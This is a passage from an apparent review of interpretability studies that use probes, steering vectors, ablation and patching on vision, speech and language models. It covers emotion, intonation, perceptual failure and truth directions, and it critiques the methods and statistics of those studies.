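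The 27.8-point gap has two parts. The model scores each of the four options and picks the one with the highest score. A linear classifier fitted to those scores alone did 9.7 points better on average, so the scores contain information that is lost by picking the highest. One cause is a consistent bias toward certain options. Correcting for this bias without emotion labels improved the models' answers by 1.0 to 13.9 points in all ten combinations of model and recordings. Fitting the classifier to the whole activation added another 18.1 points, which come from information missing from the option scores.

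To test whether this extra information affects the answer, the researchers paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. At an intermediate layer, they replaced one recording's component in a four-dimensional subspace with the other's. They did this with three subspaces. The first contained the directions that the output layer uses to score the options. The second was perpendicular to the first and contained directions that a probe had selected for predicting emotion. The third was random and served as a control.

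Replacing the option-scoring directions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than the control did. For the probe-selected directions, the difference was at most 2.1 points. Yet three of those directions were enough to identify new speakers' emotions in 48% to 95% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

In one model, replacing the probe-selected directions at layer 20 shifted the option scores towards the other recording's emotion, but usually by too little to change the answer. Counting changed answers misses such small shifts. Peng and Nuchged also point out that the model may use emotion through more than four directions, or through nonlinear combinations.

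A companion study, *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), added intonation, using questions and statements with matched wording. The activations of one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the prompt described the intonation in words. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the model represented the right category, but its answers reflected that category less than they did when a written cue was supplied.

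Peng and Nuchged then steered the models by adding the difference between two class means. This moved the answer scores in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations they tested. In one model, the share of angry clips labelled angry rose from 36.6% to 100%. However, a model that labels every clip angry would also reach 100%, and with strong enough steering some clips from the other class switched labels. Peng and Nuchged therefore describe the effect as a bias towards one answer and don't claim that it restores correct answers.

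The two studies edited different things, so their findings about whether readable emotion affects answers need not conflict. The first excluded the option-scoring directions from its probe-selected subspace, while a difference of class means can include them. A concept vector may therefore both predict and steer, with one part causing most of the steering and another contributing only to the prediction.

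### Perceptual and cognitive failure

When a vision-language model wrongly answers a question about a picture, the information may be missing from its activations, or it may be present but not lead to the right answer. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, call the first a *perceptual failure* and the second a *cognitive failure*. They used a driving simulator to produce traffic scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way an object faces. They fitted linear probes throughout five small models, one of them in two versions.

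A probe could read the presence of an object from the middle of the vision encoder to the last layer of the language model. Orientation usually had no direction of its own in the activations, though a probe could sometimes recover it from the spatial layout of the vision encoder's patches, mostly for nearby objects. All the concepts quickly became harder to read as objects got farther away. Some of the model's wrong answers were cognitive failures, in which a probe could still separate the scenes.

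Whether a failure counts as perceptual or cognitive depends on what the probe can do. Theodoridis and colleagues call a failure perceptual when a linear probe can't read out the information, though they acknowledge that the information may survive in another form. A cognitive failure may partly reflect the probe's easier task. The probe only has to separate versions of nearly identical scenes, while the model has to answer a question that could be about any scene.

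In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested multimodal models on two sets of videos showing physically possible and impossible events. The models were at most 54% accurate, close to guessing, while people reach about 80% on one of the sets. On that set, small nonlinear probes detected cues to plausibility in the vision encoders' output, and the researchers conclude that the language models fail to use them. On the harder set, the probes did no better than chance at any stage tested, so the problem seems to arise before the language model.

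### Which part of a probe direction affects the output?

A probe direction may affect the output even if its most heavily weighted parts don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a direction that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to give false answers and had it label 1,600 statements "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at one layer into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe and, separately, by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

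Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Repeated tests with sets of equal size provide a comparison for these figures.

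| What was removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the steepest effect on the answer | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

So this probe direction does affect the model's answers. But the probe's weights alone aren't enough to find the responsible features, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. The low figure for the steepest features suggests that directional derivatives can also mislead, since a steep slope at the current activation didn't predict a large effect of removal.

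The figures of 27% and 6% overstate the difference between the shared and probe-only features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. The shared features should also have some advantage, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False" (86, against 4 the other way, in one test where accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%), so the features push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true.

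### Emotion vectors

The most thorough evidence that a multimodal model responds to directions for feelings comes from Xing and colleagues, who built vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures. They added a vector at every image token while the model looked at a face:

h ← h + s·ρ·v

Here v has length 1, ρ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and s sets the strength. The experiment used faces that the model had classified correctly in a separate run.

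In Qwen3-VL, with s = 0.5 and faces from AffectNet, the log-probability of the added emotion rose by 4.96 on average, while that of the other five fell by 1.43. A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, so the model must typically have given the added emotion a probability below 1% beforehand. Random vectors of the same length raised the log-probability by 0.19. Subtracting the emotion vectors had the opposite effect. Adding them raised the log-probability less in the other two models, by 2.19 and 1.29.

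Vectors made from stories worked almost as well on these faces (4.77 in Qwen3-VL), although their cosine with the picture vectors was only 0.25. Vectors from Ministral-3 had essentially no effect in Qwen3-VL until the researchers applied the rotation fitted to ordinary photographs, after which they raised the log-probability by 3.33. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and can't be explained by the size of the disturbance.

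To test whether the vectors changed other answers, the researchers also asked the model about gender. Steering changed 47% of the emotion answers on a second set of faces and 2% of the gender answers. The anger and fear vectors also moved judgements of the person towards "dangerous", and the happiness vector moved them towards "safe". The gender comparison is good evidence that steering is selective, though one gender answer may be so much more probable than the other that even a fairly large shift doesn't change the model's answer.

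Steering shows that the model's emotion answers can respond to these directions. To test whether the model uses them in ordinary recognition, Xing and colleagues subtracted the average of the six vectors from each one and removed the subspace that the resulting vectors span. This impaired recognition substantially more than removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removal is stronger evidence of normal use than steering because it takes away something the model had computed from the face itself.

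### The valence axis

Radwan applied directional ablation to an axis built from nine groups of emotional passages, removing it at every layer and token in three language models. The test was to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop, in points | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
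| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 | 0.88 ± 1.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 | 0.08 ± 0.19 |

These accuracies come from a logistic regression fitted to the unedited activations and then applied to the edited ones. The drop therefore shows that a sentiment probe relied on the valence axis, but not that the model's own answers would have changed. The ablation could even lower the probe's accuracy without removing much information. If the average projection onto the axis was far from zero, setting every projection to zero shifts the scores in one direction on average, and a probe with a fixed cut-off may then put most sentences in one class. Refitting the probe after the ablation would show how much information was lost.

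Radwan's steering results give another reason for doubt. Adding the axis during generation changed the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 between the strength of the edit and the sentiment. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were below 0.05. The two largest ablation drops were in Qwen models, where steering had no clear effect on sentiment.

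The preprint also reports that the drops are at least 12 standard deviations beyond the random controls, and 196 for Qwen3 8B. Three random directions per model are too few to support these figures. Even if the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it. For Qwen3 1.7B, a t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.009, whereas 12 standard deviations would give around 10⁻³³ if the true standard deviation were known. Without assuming a normal distribution, we can only rank the axis against its three controls, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

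Testing more random directions would fix the statistics, but the control would still be too weak, because removing one random direction from a space of thousands of dimensions changes almost nothing. A fairer control, as when checking a concept vector's correlation, would be an axis computed in the same way from randomly assembled groups. Still, the 37-point drop is far too large to dismiss as noise, and it shows that the sentiment probe depends much more on this axis than on an arbitrary direction.

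### Category labels and human ratings

None of these intervention studies used a direction fitted to average ratings of beauty, valence or arousal. The counting and driving studies used facts set by the people or software that made the images, and the truth probe used the truth of factual statements. The speech studies used emotion categories and whether an utterance was a question or a statement. Xing and colleagues steered with vectors for six emotion categories, although they compared the arrangement of those vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal. The film-review labels in Radwan's ablation test derive from people's judgements of sentiment, but they have only two classes.

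With ratings, we could check how much an answer changes, while a category test can only show that it changes from one label to another. If we move the projection by the amount that normally separates photographs rated 4 and 5, a model that uses the direction as a measure of beauty should raise its own rating by about one point.

### From an intervention to normal use

An edit can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, and larger edits are more likely to do so. Suppose real photographs have projections from 0 to 3 on a beauty direction, and one unit in a later layer computes max(0, p − 5), where p is the projection. The unit gives 0 for every real photograph, but steering p to 7 makes it give 2, which changes the model's output.

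Edits in published studies are often large. With s = 0.5, Xing and colleagues' edit is half as long as a typical activation. If activations varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, and the edit would be 32 times that. Real activations vary more along some directions, so the true ratio may be much smaller, but the edit probably still goes beyond the normal range. A smaller edit, with s = 0.1, still raised the added emotion's log-probability in Qwen3-VL by 1.66. In the study of intonation and emotion, an edit of strength 1 moves the average clip of one class to the average of the other, and the 100% figure for angry clips comes from an edit of strength 2. Edits would be easier to judge if researchers gave their size in standard deviations of the natural projection scores.

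An edited activation can stay within the normal range along one direction and still combine a high beauty score with other values that never occur with it in real photographs. Patching has the same problem when it copies only one component.

Ablation can also fail to detect that a model uses a property. Suppose two dimensions both hold a photograph's beauty score and the output is the larger of the two. If the score is 3, setting either dimension to zero leaves the output at 3, so each seems unnecessary, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A model may likewise hold copies of a property in other directions, tokens or layers, so an ablation that leaves the output unchanged shows only that the model didn't need that particular copy. An edit may also fail because it uses an unsuitable vector. In Savietto and colleagues' colour experiments, probe weights often failed to change the answer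 where vectors made from averages succeeded.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a subtler problem, called *dormant pathways*. A direction can combine a part that carries the property but doesn't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but doesn't normally carry the property. For example, suppose b is a photograph's beauty, the activation is (2b, 0, b), and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The first number tracks beauty but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third is the real pathway, because it both tracks beauty and affects the output.

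We patch from a photograph with b = 1 into one with b = −1, whose output is −1.

| Direction patched | Activation after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) passes both of the usual tests. Its projection score is proportional to beauty, and patching along it gives exactly the source photograph's output. But the direction leaves out the third number, the only one through which beauty normally affects the output. The patch works because it uses a difference in the first number to set the second number to 2, when the second number is always 0 without patching.

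Researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. For (1, 1, 0), this leaves (0, 1, 0), and the effect disappears. The difference of means, which is proportional to (2, 0, 1), keeps its full effect when reduced to (0, 0, 1). A difference of means is generally less prone to this problem than a direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output, because a dimension that doesn't vary with the property gets an entry near zero in the difference of means.

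Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. They showed that intuitively good explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the test can reject directions it should accept. They also attributed the illusions found in real language models to how the directions were trained and evaluated. If they are right, a direction that loses its effect in this check needs a closer look, but the loss alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.
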